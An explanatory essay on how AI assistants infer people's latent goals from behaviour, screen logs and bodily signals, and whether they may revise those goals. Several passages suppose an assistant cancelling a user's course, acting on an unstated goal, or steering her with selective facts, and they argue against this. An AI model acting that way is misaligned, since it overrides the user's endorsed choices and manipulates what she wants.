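# Inferring what a person really wants from behaviour and bodily signals, and when an AI may revise their goals

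## What is inferred, from which signals, and what revising a goal means

Goal inference means trying to work out what a person wants from evidence other than what they say they want. The evidence can be what they do, what they type, how they move, or sensor readings from the heart, face or brain. Older systems did this crudely, by sorting search queries into a few fixed kinds of intent. Language models can now propose goals in open-ended prose, including goals that take months or years to reach. When the inferred goal differs from the stated one, the system has to choose which to serve.

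In an invented example, Maya, an accountant, tells her AI assistant to keep her evenings free for a law course. Over the next ten evenings, she studies on four and plays the piano on six. Her watch records a raised heart rate when she opens the course page. At least three explanations fit. She may want to qualify as a lawyer but dread the exam. She may want to qualify but be too exhausted after work to study. Or she may no longer want to qualify, and may not have admitted it, even to herself. Practice papers would help if she dreads the exam, and a lighter timetable would help if she is exhausted, but neither would help if she no longer wants to qualify.

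### Goals, inner states and signals

In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) use a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of a desired future state. A *stated goal* is what the person says they want. Maya's is only to have evenings free for the course. A *latent goal* is one the person has not stated but someone else attributes to them. Qualifying as a lawyer is therefore a latent goal. It is the obvious reading of Maya's request, but she might have enrolled to understand contracts better in her present job, or to please her father.

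Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* Someone uses a spreadsheet to work out whether they can afford to move to another city, and texts their partner about the schools there. They may want a settled home to raise their children in, or they may no longer fit in where they live and want to leave. The researchers argue that sometimes neither more observation nor a stronger model will settle which it is.

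A "latent" goal may be one that a person knows but keeps quiet about, has never put into words, or is unaware of. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. This is good evidence that people give incomplete lists of what they want, but much weaker evidence for hidden goals that they would deny having, since the participants recognised the objectives they had missed.

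An *inner state* is the person's condition at the moment, including emotions, beliefs, attention, fatigue and intentions. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for human-shaped robots, lists goals alongside knowledge, emotions, stress, workload and beliefs as things a robot should estimate. For Maya, it helps to treat goals separately, because her inner state can change overnight while her goal stays the same. Her dread at the course page is a mood. Her conviction that she will fail is a belief, and if that belief is false, correcting it might ease the dread. "I'll study on Tuesday at seven" is an intention, a commitment to a particular act, and she can break it every week while still wanting to qualify. Any of these could lead her to play the piano instead of studying, even though her goal hasn't changed.

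A *signal* is any observation that serves as evidence. Liu and colleagues mention gaze, posture, speech and task performance; Maya's assistant has her instruction, the ten evenings and the heart rate. Some of these signals indicate a goal more directly than others. A raised pulse is good evidence of bodily arousal but weak evidence of any ambition, since fear, guilt, excitement or climbing stairs would also produce it. The evenings are more direct evidence because they record choices, but those choices are all in the past. Molinaro and colleagues point out that most available evidence is about the past while goals are about the future, so a system can explain accurately what someone has done and still miss what they want to do next.

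### Signals that assistants already collect

Maya's assistant needs no special equipment. Business Standard's *Within 6 months, ChatGPT could watch your screen, record calls* describes Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT desktop app for Macs. It logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps in a searchable timeline, and can suggest automations based on the user's habits. 9to5Mac reported that it replaced Chronicle, an earlier experiment that relied on screenshots. Microsoft's Recall captures snapshots of the active screen. Users choose whether to turn on either feature. In an interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expects a descendant of ChatGPT that watches the screen all the time, along with every meeting and call, to become useful within about six months.

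AI systems are also gaining access to data about the body. In July, OpenAI announced that users in the United States could connect Apple Health and their medical records to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). By November, an Android version could help people interpret their fitness tracker data, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026).

An AI can have plenty of data about a person's body and still misread it. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026) recounts how Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post gave an early version of the integration ten years of Apple Watch data, including 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his cardiac health. It gave him an F. His doctor dismissed the grade, and when Fowler repeated the question, the answers ranged from F to B. This was one man's data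 and a beta release from January, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the current product is. A physician can check cardiac health independently, but there is no comparable examination for whether Maya's pulse meant fear.

The record is also incomplete. According to OpenAI's instructions, Computer History can use only the activity it captured. The user also chooses which apps and websites to include. If Maya reads a printed textbook on the train every morning, her assistant's record will still show her studying only on four evenings in ten.

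### From evidence to an estimate

To get from signals to a goal, a system combines three things. The *prior* is how probable each explanation was before the evidence came in. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. To set the likelihoods, the system needs a *rationality model*, an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their behaviour, errors included. Out of these comes the *posterior*, the probability of each explanation once the evidence has been taken into account. (The rule for combining them is Bayes' rule, but counting heads gives the same answer.)

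If 100 people made Maya's request, 50 might want to qualify and fear the exam, 30 might want to qualify and be exhausted, and 20 might no longer want to qualify. How many in each group we would expect to go on to have ten evenings like hers depends on the rationality model. Under a lenient model, people who want something often avoid working for it, while under a strict one they nearly always do what serves their goal.

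| Explanation | People out of 100 | Lenient model: chance of such evenings | People who remain | Strict model: chance of such evenings | People who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to qualify, fears the exam | 50 | 10% | 5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Wants to qualify, exhausted | 30 | 10% | 3 | 1% | 0.3 |
| No longer wants to qualify | 20 | 30% | 6 | 30% | 6 |
| Probability of wanting to qualify | 80% | | 8 of 14, or 57% | | 0.8 of 6.8, or 12% |

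Under the lenient model, the assistant should still think it more likely than not that Maya wants to qualify, while under the strict model it should be fairly confident that she doesn't. Her behaviour is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how closely people's actions follow their goals.

The assistant has not yet considered the student's heart rate. A raised heart rate would make fear more likely, provided the assistant has reason to think that a student's pulse rises more often from fear than from guilt about giving up.

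### Three things that "revising a goal" can mean

If the assistant uses the lenient model and lowers its confidence that Maya wants to qualify from 80% to 57%, it is *updating the estimate*. This changes only its belief about what she wants, not anything in her life. If it cancels her enrolment, it is *substituting a goal*, because it acts for her on a goal other than the one she stated. If it talks her out of the course, it is *influencing a goal*, because its conduct changes what she wants. *Goal revision* covers all three, so an argument for one can easily be mistaken for permission to do another.

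Current products are capable of cancelling an enrolment. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that it says can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In December OpenAI extended them from Pro to Plus subscribers, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they can now sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. Purchases inside ChatGPT still need the user's approval. Altman has also said that the screen-watching assistant he predicts would only offer suggestions and carry out tasks, not make decisions for people. This is some reassurance that the assistant would not decide in the user's place, but less reassurance that it would not influence the user's decisions, since people can be talked out of a plan by suggestions.

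The evidence that justified the new estimate doesn't also justify cancelling the course, partly because a mistaken cancellation does more harm than a mistaken estimate. If the 57% estimate is wrong, the next ten evenings will help to correct it. Cancelling at 57% takes the course away from someone who probably still wants it. Even at the strict model's 12%, the assistant would cancel a wanted course about one time in eight, and Maya might lose her fee and her place, when asking her would have taken a few seconds.

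Even if the assistant were 99% sure what Maya wants, that would not give it the authority to withdraw her. Molinaro and colleagues hold that a goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically get the same status as one its owner has explicitly endorsed. They would have the system propose the inferred goal as a candidate for the person to revise. *Endorsement* is the person's considered acceptance of an inferred goal or of a change in their goals, and no number of logged evenings can replace it.

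Influencing a person also spoils the evidence about what they want. Suppose the assistant suspects that Maya has lost interest, and spends a week mentioning how hard the exam is and how well she already plays. If she then withdraws, that doesn't confirm the assistant's guess, because its remarks could have caused her to withdraw. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that safety research usually treats human intent as if nothing outside could affect it, even though AI systems help shape it. That seems right. They also claim that systems built to satisfy people's intentions will converge on changing those intentions, but a conceptual argument and simulations of simple environments are rather thin support for so general a claim.

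In practice the boundaries are blurry. Liu and colleagues treat inferring a person's state, predicting their behaviour and intervening as separate layers of a robot's design, but they also note that a robot can intervene without words, for example by holding back the next plate because its human partner is still busy with the last step. Similarly, after lowering its estimate, Maya's assistant might stop reminding her about the course, or let a dinner invitation through on an evening she had asked it to protect. It would then be acting on a goal she never stated, even though it had cancelled nothing. An update is therefore harmless only as long as the assistant's behaviour doesn't change with it. Even asking the neutral question "do you still want to do this?" could make her doubt her goal.

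### The argument for letting an AI revise goals

The case for going beyond an update can be set out in four steps:

1. People often act against what they really want.
2. An AI can infer what they really want.
3. Whoever knows better what a person really wants should act on it.
4. So the AI may revise the person's goals.

(There are competing accounts of what "really want" refers to, and the argument needs the phrase to keep one meaning all the way down.)

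It is hard to deny that people often act against what they really want, but the assistant can't tell from this alone which of Maya's actions to discount. She may want to be a lawyer, in which case playing the piano is the lapse, or she may want an evening at the piano, in which case the lapse was enrolling.

If people err often, it is harder to defend the argument's next claim, that an AI can infer what they really want. Inference from behaviour works only if behaviour depends on goals to some degree, and the more error the rationality model allows, the less any action reveals. Suppose that everyone in the table has a 30% chance of ten evenings like Maya's, whatever they want. The probability that she wants to qualify then returns to its starting value of 80%, and the assistant has learned nothing. So a defender of the argument has to say both that people err often and that their errors follow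 patterns regular enough to model. That could be true, since fear of an exam might look quite different from loss of interest, given the right signals. But it is an empirical claim that has to be tested for each kind of error. Accurate prediction wouldn't be enough to establish it either. It is easy to predict that Maya will sit down at the piano tonight, but that prediction follows from all three explanations.

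The claim that whoever knows better should act is a value judgement, which sensor data cannot establish. Mitelut and colleagues worry about human agency, yet they concede in a footnote that AI systems that choose goals for people might turn out safer, and better for well-being, than systems that pursue the goals people choose. But Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chi and co-workers in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when the AI-generated goals were equally relevant and better formulated. If that result holds up, a goal can motivate people less because someone else supplied it. An AI may also know better about some things and not others. The assistant probably has a more accurate count of Maya's study evenings than she does, but it may have a much worse idea of whether she would regret giving up.

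Even if all the premises are true, they don't support the whole conclusion. Updating an estimate of a goal requires only that inference be possible, while substituting a goal requires all the premises. Influencing a goal doesn't follow from them, because knowing what Maya wants is a reason to serve that want, not to replace it. A defender could reply that talking her out of the course would only bring her stated goal back into line with her real one. But this assumes she really wants only one thing, and her request and her evenings at the piano suggest different wants.

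## Deciding which of a person's wants to infer

Maya asked for free evenings and then spent most of them at the piano. Before her assistant can infer what she wants, its designer has to decide which kind of want it should look for. There are at least six kinds, and the choice matters even in ordinary moments. Suppose it is seven o'clock on a free evening and Maya has just sat down to play.

| Target | What the assistant has to find out | What it does when she sits down to play |
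|---|---|---|
| Momentary impulse | What she feels like doing now | Silences her phone and lets her play |
| Stated goal | What she asked for | Keeps turning down invitations and doesn't mention the piano |
| Preference shown in choice | What she picks when both are open to her | Starts reserving evenings for the piano, which she chose six times in ten |
| The desire she wants to have | Which of her desires she would like to win | Reminds her of the course, if she wishes she felt like studying |
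| What she would want if informed and reflective | Which facts she lacks, and what she would conclude from them | Tells her that she can resit the exam, if she believes she can't |
| Her welfare | What is good for her, whether or not she wants it | Suggests an early night, if lack of sleep is harming her |

Economists call a preference shown in choice a *revealed preference*. Revealed preferences are easy to collect, but Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that they lump a person's values together with addiction, impulse and social pressure. Someone who puts career ahead of relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or pressure from other people. Similarly, if Maya enrolled to please her father, her enrolment alone would not show it.

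The most ambitious version of informed wanting is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He proposed it for a far more powerful system than Maya's assistant, acting for humanity as a whole. The system would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes converged. In his example for a single person, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, and Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. Yudkowsky called this a short distance to extrapolate. The method is much harder to trust over a long distance. After ten years of reflection, Maya might reach a conclusion that would baffle her today, and the assistant would have no obvious way to show her now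 that it had extrapolated correctly.

### Mistakes about means and conflicts between ends

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. An assistant that acted on his impulse, his request or his choice would hand him the petrol. If someone told him what it was, he would no longer want to drink it but would still want gin, because his mistake was about the means to what he wanted.

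Williams used the case in a 1979 paper about reasons for acting. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), he held that a reason can motivate a person only if it connects to some motivation they already have. Philosophers still disagree about his argument, and Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) contends that everyone has misread it. An assistant doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because it only needs to know that the man wants gin and doesn't want petrol.

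Information is less help to the two drug addicts described in *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person* (Frankfurt, 1971). Both crave the drug and take it, and we can suppose that both know exactly what it does. The unwilling addict has two conflicting ends, but he hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would do whatever he could to get it back if it faded, as the course notes *Frankfurt's Theory* explain.

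A willing addict and an unwilling addict would have the same purchase records, so a system that inferred preferences from choices would keep supplying both with the drug. A system that looked for the desire each man wants to have would help the unwilling addict abstain and leave the willing one alone. A system that served their welfare would probably try to get both off the drug.

Frankfurt's target is attractive because the person, rather than the assistant, chooses which desire takes priority. But a desire about one's desires is still a desire, and the philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why it should have any special authority. Maya may wish she felt like studying only because her father always wanted a lawyer in the family. The assistant would then be strengthening her father's wish as much as hers.

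A preference adapted to deprivation is harder still. Jon Elster wrote about such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used them to argue against measuring people's well-being by whether they get what they want. A woman whose family never let her go to school may say she has no wish to study. Her impulses, words and choices all agree, and she is content to have these desires. With four of the six targets, the assistant would therefore leave things as they are.

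Her lack of interest in school may come partly from a mistaken belief that no school would take her. If so, the assistant can tell her about one that would, and she may find that she wants to go. If she still doesn't, she has no false belief to correct and no inner conflict to resolve, so the assistant could press on only by relying on a theory of what makes a life go well. Some such theory may be right, but a system that acted on one could overrule any contented person with modest wants, including a monk.

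We can sort the three explanations of Maya's evenings in a similar way. If she feels dread because she thinks a fail is final, her dread is based on a mistake. If she is exhausted, there is no mistake and no conflict between her ends. If she no longer wants to qualify, her request conflicts with her present wishes, and no fact about the exam would reconcile them.

### When the request misdescribes the goal

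People who know exactly what they want can still ask for the wrong thing, because what they ask for depends on what they expect the listener to do. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, meaning tea made from good leaves. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user may have forgotten to mention quality, or may never have considered that anyone would use the poor leaves. The paper defines a stated goal as misaligned if the robot could achieve everything the person stated but miss something the person intended.

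Their solution treats the user's false beliefs about the robot as evidence of what he wants. Suppose he also explains that to make the tea, the robot should fetch the ladder, climb it and take down the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan, but it can work out what the kitchen would look like if the plan had succeeded, with the tea made, the good leaves used and the ladder moved. On their assumptions, that result includes everything the user wants, along with side effects he doesn't care about. If the robot can produce the whole result another way, it doesn't need to ask which parts matter. Otherwise, it asks about them one at a time.

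The wording of the robot's question is important. Asking "are you sure you only need tea?" won't reveal a person's unstated wants, because people don't think to list what they take for granted, such as that tea should contain water. But they can easily answer if the robot asks whether they would mind tea made without water.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tried their algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, it found an acceptable plan without asking anything. In the block-stacking problems it asked nearly every question available, and in one problem about a rover it averaged 29 questions, enough to annoy most users. No people took part. The researchers simulated the user's false beliefs by deleting pieces of the robot's own model at random. They then gave the algorithm full access to those beliefs, whereas a real assistant would have to guess what its user believes about it.

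Maya could easily make this kind of mistake. When she asked for free evenings, she expected her assistant to turn down drinks with colleagues. It can see her whole calendar, so it also turns down her sister's birthday dinner. The assistant has done what she said, and she hasn't changed her mind or hidden anything. It wouldn't find the problem by looking for a hidden motive, because her only mistake was about what the assistant would do.

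### What engagement leaves out

Choices can mislead even a system whose only goal is to please its user. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. They model the user as an impulsive *System 1*, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a forward-looking *System 2*, whose preferences they stipulate to be the user's actual ones.

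After each item, system 2 is still interested in more with probability *q*. While it is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Meanwhile, with probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1 and the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 would prefer. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness". This gives two formulas:

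- Expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that system 2 wants, and the second covers the overrun. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose that Maya watches videos after work, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. (The numbers are invented, but the formulas are theirs.)

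| Videos on offer | *q* | *p* | Expected videos watched | Expected benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Maya may have gained a lot or nothing from watching ten videos, and a platform that measures only the length of her session can't tell which. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can adjust only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. But they allow that moreish content can also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before diverging.

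That proof is about a model, so it shows how engagement and benefit could diverge but not how often they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied real users in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

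Users preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a tiny difference relative to how widely the ratings vary. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one. A ranking that increases engagement can therefore go against users' stated preferences, but the audit found this for political tweets and not for tweets overall, and the gap was modest.

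Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets shown to each person using that person's survey answers. The new feed was less angry and hostile, but most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Answering a survey question about a tweet takes more thought than lingering on it, but falls well short of the informed reflection Yudkowsky had in mind. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered their feeds at a single point in time.

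A later study of the same platform, by then called X, suggests that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, while posts that the algorithm promoted had a negative correlation of −0.15. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The posts that people liked or reposted also matched their values, but those they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The analysis of individual engagement included only 149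 participants, and the researchers say that their explanation still needs a causal test.

If they are right, Maya's assistant should not count all her actions equally. Enrolling on a course is like following an account, because she was choosing what she would see later. Clicking away from the course page at nine in the evening is more like a reply, because she was reacting to what was already in front of her.

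### Wanting and liking

Kleinberg and colleagues' two systems are a modelling device, but there is biological evidence that pursuing something and enjoying it can separate. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes *wanting*, the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. He and his colleagues studied rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. The rats would not seek out food or eat it, but when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips much as healthy rats do. Rats with raised dopamine worked harder for sugar but showed no more pleasure when they got it. Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, and people have more complicated pleasures than sugar, but the two findings fit together well, and they also fit the experience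 of addicts who crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

The word "preference" obscures this difference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it can mean being disposed to choose something, liking it, or judging it better all things considered. Maya might reach for her phone without enjoying it, or love the piano but feel little pull towards it. She might also be firmly committed to qualifying even though she neither craves nor enjoys contract law. Her ten evenings are evidence of what she was disposed to choose, and the assistant needs a further argument to infer what she likes or what she judges better.

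### Whether there is a consistent person inside

Much of this assumes that a definite set of preferences remains once impulse and error are removed. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised that assumption in 2016. They argued that behavioural economists who try to "purify" people's preferences are imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

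A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if the customer reasoned perfectly, they could still have two preferences, one for each layout of the counter. No rule of logic makes cake or fruit the right choice, and finding a dish more tempting when it is nearer isn't an error of reasoning. Maya may be the same, studying when the textbook is on her desk and playing the piano when its lid is up. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 has settled preferences only because the researchers assumed it does.

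Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a related conclusion by another route. They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that the values can be too different to trade off. One of their examples is a choice between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each of their values, weighs those evaluations against one another where they can, and then decides. Maya might judge the law better for her independence and the piano better for her happiness, and never have weighed one against the other. An assistant that reported her "true" preference would then be reporting something that didn't yet exist. (Even settled preferences can change later,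 and behaviour alone may fail to identify them, but those are separate difficulties.)

Economists have tried to fix the idea by counting only the preferences a person would have with full information, or in the absence of conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions to exclude, and that the preferences themselves can't settle either question.

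These objections are strong against any system that claims to recover a person's complete and consistent ranking of outcomes, but much weaker against everyday corrections. To stop the man drinking petrol, a friend needs to know only one thing he wants and one thing he has wrong, and needn't assume that his other preferences are consistent. The same is true of Fred's box and of telling Maya that she can resit. The person can also confirm this kind of correction on the spot.

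Such corrections don't settle whether Maya should prefer law to music, though. And the assistant can push her even with true information if it is selective. If it tells her the failure rate but leaves out the resits, it has probably made her more likely to give up.

### What to write down before collecting data

A designer who starts from the available data will probably end up with whichever target the data happen to measure, which for an assistant that logs clicks is revealed preference. So it is worth putting a few decisions in writing first. For Maya's assistant they might read:

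1. The target, in words that Maya could understand and dispute. "What Maya would choose to do with her evenings if she had the facts about the exam right" is specific enough to be wrong. "What Maya really wants" isn't.
2. The facts that count as being informed, and who chose them. The list should include the resits as well as the failure rate.
3. The signals that bear on the target, and how much each one counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, so her enrolment might count for more than any single evening.
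4. What the assistant assumes that Maya believes about it, including which invitations she expects it to refuse.
5. Which gaps it may close by supplying a fact, and which it must leave to her because two of her ends conflict.
6. What result would show that the estimate is wrong.
7. Whether "she hasn't decided" is a possible answer.

Indecision is easy to leave out, and leaving it out changes the result. In all three of the explanations considered earlier for Maya's evenings, she had made up her mind. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 people who make her request are undecided, that the other groups shrink in proportion, and that 30% of the undecided would have ten evenings like hers. Under the lenient model, the probability that she wants to qualify then falls from 57% to 37%, with a 28% probability that she no longer wants to and a 35% probability that she hasn't decided. With only the original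 three explanations, the assistant would have divided that 35% between wanting to qualify and not wanting to, and couldn't have noticed that it had done so.

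## Inferring goals from actions, hesitation and gaze

The standard method for inferring a person's goal from their behaviour is *inverse planning*. It reverses ordinary planning by starting with what the person did and working out which goal would have led them to do it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The procedure goes like this:

1. List the goals the person might have, and give each one a prior probability.
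2. For each goal, predict what a person who had it would do.
3. Compare the predictions with what the person did.
4. Raise the probability of the goals that predicted it well, lower the others, and repeat after the next action.

Making the predictions is most of the work, because the system has to solve the person's planning problem again for every goal on its list. It also needs a rationality model, and the usual choice is the *Boltzmann rule*, which goes back to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959:

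P(action) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the system works out exp(*β* × value) for every available action and divides each result by the total. The number *β* (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the more valuable action. When *β* is 0, they choose at random, and as *β* rises, they take the best action more often. The rule also makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones, which is part of its appeal.

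To apply it to Maya, suppose that an evening of her preferred activity is worth 1 to her and an evening of the other is worth 0. If she still wants to qualify, she prefers studying, and if she doesn't, she prefers the piano. (The calculation leaves out fear and exhaustion, because in both cases she still wants to qualify.) Each piano evening multiplies the odds that she no longer wants to qualify by exp(*β*), and each study evening divides them by the same amount. Six piano evenings and four study evenings therefore multiply the odds by exp(2*β*). The prior probability that she wants to qualify is 80%, so the prior odds that she doesn't are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

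| *β* | Chance that she does what she prefers on a given evening | Ten evenings multiply the odds by | Probability that she no longer wants to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 54.6 | 93% |

If *β* is 0.2, the assistant should still believe that Maya wants to be a lawyer, but if *β* is 1, it should believe that she probably doesn't. As with the lenient and strict models earlier, the answer depends on the assumed reliability of her choices.

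The assistant can learn something about *β* from the ten evenings. If Maya reliably did what she preferred, a split of six to four would be surprising whatever she wanted. If the assistant starts out thinking that 0.2 and 1 are equally likely, the evenings make 0.2 more than three times as likely as 1, and averaging over the two values gives a 36% probability that she no longer wants to qualify. But this only compares two values of *β* within one rule, and no amount of behaviour can prove that the rule is the right model of her errors.

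Setting *β* low as a precaution delays a wrong conclusion about someone who regularly avoids what she wants to do, but doesn't prevent it, because the rule still assumes that people do what they want more often than not. If Maya kept up the same pattern for 100 evenings, with 60 at the piano and 40 at her books, even a *β* of 0.2 would give a 93% probability that she had given up on the law.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same reasoning to reward functions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. For Maya, this means estimating how much each activity is worth to her. If *β* is 1, her split fits best when an evening at the piano is worth about 0.4 more to her than an evening of study. A graded answer like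 this suits someone who wants both things. But the method relies on the Boltzmann rule's assumption about error, so it would infer a preference for the piano even if Maya only plays because she is frightened of the exam.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The Boltzmann rule treats every lapse as random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the rule to infer goals from written descriptions, acknowledges that the rule covers only unsystematic errors. Maya's fear of an exam causes a systematic error, because it pushes her away from her books every time. Several groups have therefore modelled particular kinds of mistake instead of random noise.

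*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Its model allows for false beliefs, since someone who walks towards a closed noodle shop may not know it is closed. It also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. People who discount this way make plans and then abandon them. They may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

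This could account for both Maya's request and her evenings. Suppose an evening at the piano is worth 1 to her, and she enjoys it at once. An evening of study is worth 3, but the benefit comes five days later, with her mark for the weekly test. Let *k* be 1. A week ahead, the piano is worth 1/(1 + 7), or 0.13, and studying is worth 3/(1 + 12), or 0.23, so she asks her assistant to protect the evening for the course. At seven o'clock on the evening itself, the piano is worth 1 and studying is worth 3/(1 + 5), or 0.5, so she plays. The undiscounted value of each activity is the same at both times.

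A *naive* person doesn't foresee this reversal, while a *sophisticated* person does and arranges things to avoid it. In one of the paper's examples, Beth takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a donut shop. A detour like this is very informative, because few people go out of their way to avoid something that doesn't tempt them. If Maya began studying at the library, which has no piano, the assistant would have evidence that she wants to study and that the piano tempts her.

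Evans and colleagues gave their model three lunch trips by one imaginary person, who ate at the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model estimated a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for inconsistency over time inferred that they preferred donuts. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% (±7 points) chose the café, so they may have had no clear view either way. Neither figure measures accuracy, since an imaginary person has no real preference. But the example shows that a preference for the option someone picks most often may not be the best explanation of their behaviour.

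People also fail because they don't think far enough ahead. Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, describes a classic experiment in which a toddler watches a man carrying a stack of books bump into a closed cabinet, then goes over and opens the doors for him. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an algorithm that likewise infers a person's goal from a failed plan. They assume that a person searches for a plan up to some limit, carries out whatever partial plan they have found, and then plans again. The algorithm keeps a pool of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every action, it extends the guesses that fit and drops those that don't.

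In one test, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem but wastes its first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. The algorithm still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because the agent had walked past the door to the red gem and unlocked a door on the way to the blue one.

After three-quarters of each path, the algorithm ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, and in a task where agents spelled words with blocks it ranked the right word first 91% of the time. A baseline using inverse reinforcement learning did so 33% and 56% of the time. Much of this gap came from the amount of computation the baseline needed, as its calculations never converged in the maze. A second version of the baseline, which saw the paths in advance as no real assistant could, ranked the right goal first more often than the algorithm in all four tasks at the same three-quarters point. The imperfect paths also came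 from the planning model that the algorithm assumes. The more telling test used paths from five people, on which the algorithm was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. These are good results for behaviour that it wasn't built around, but it was choosing among only three gems or five words.

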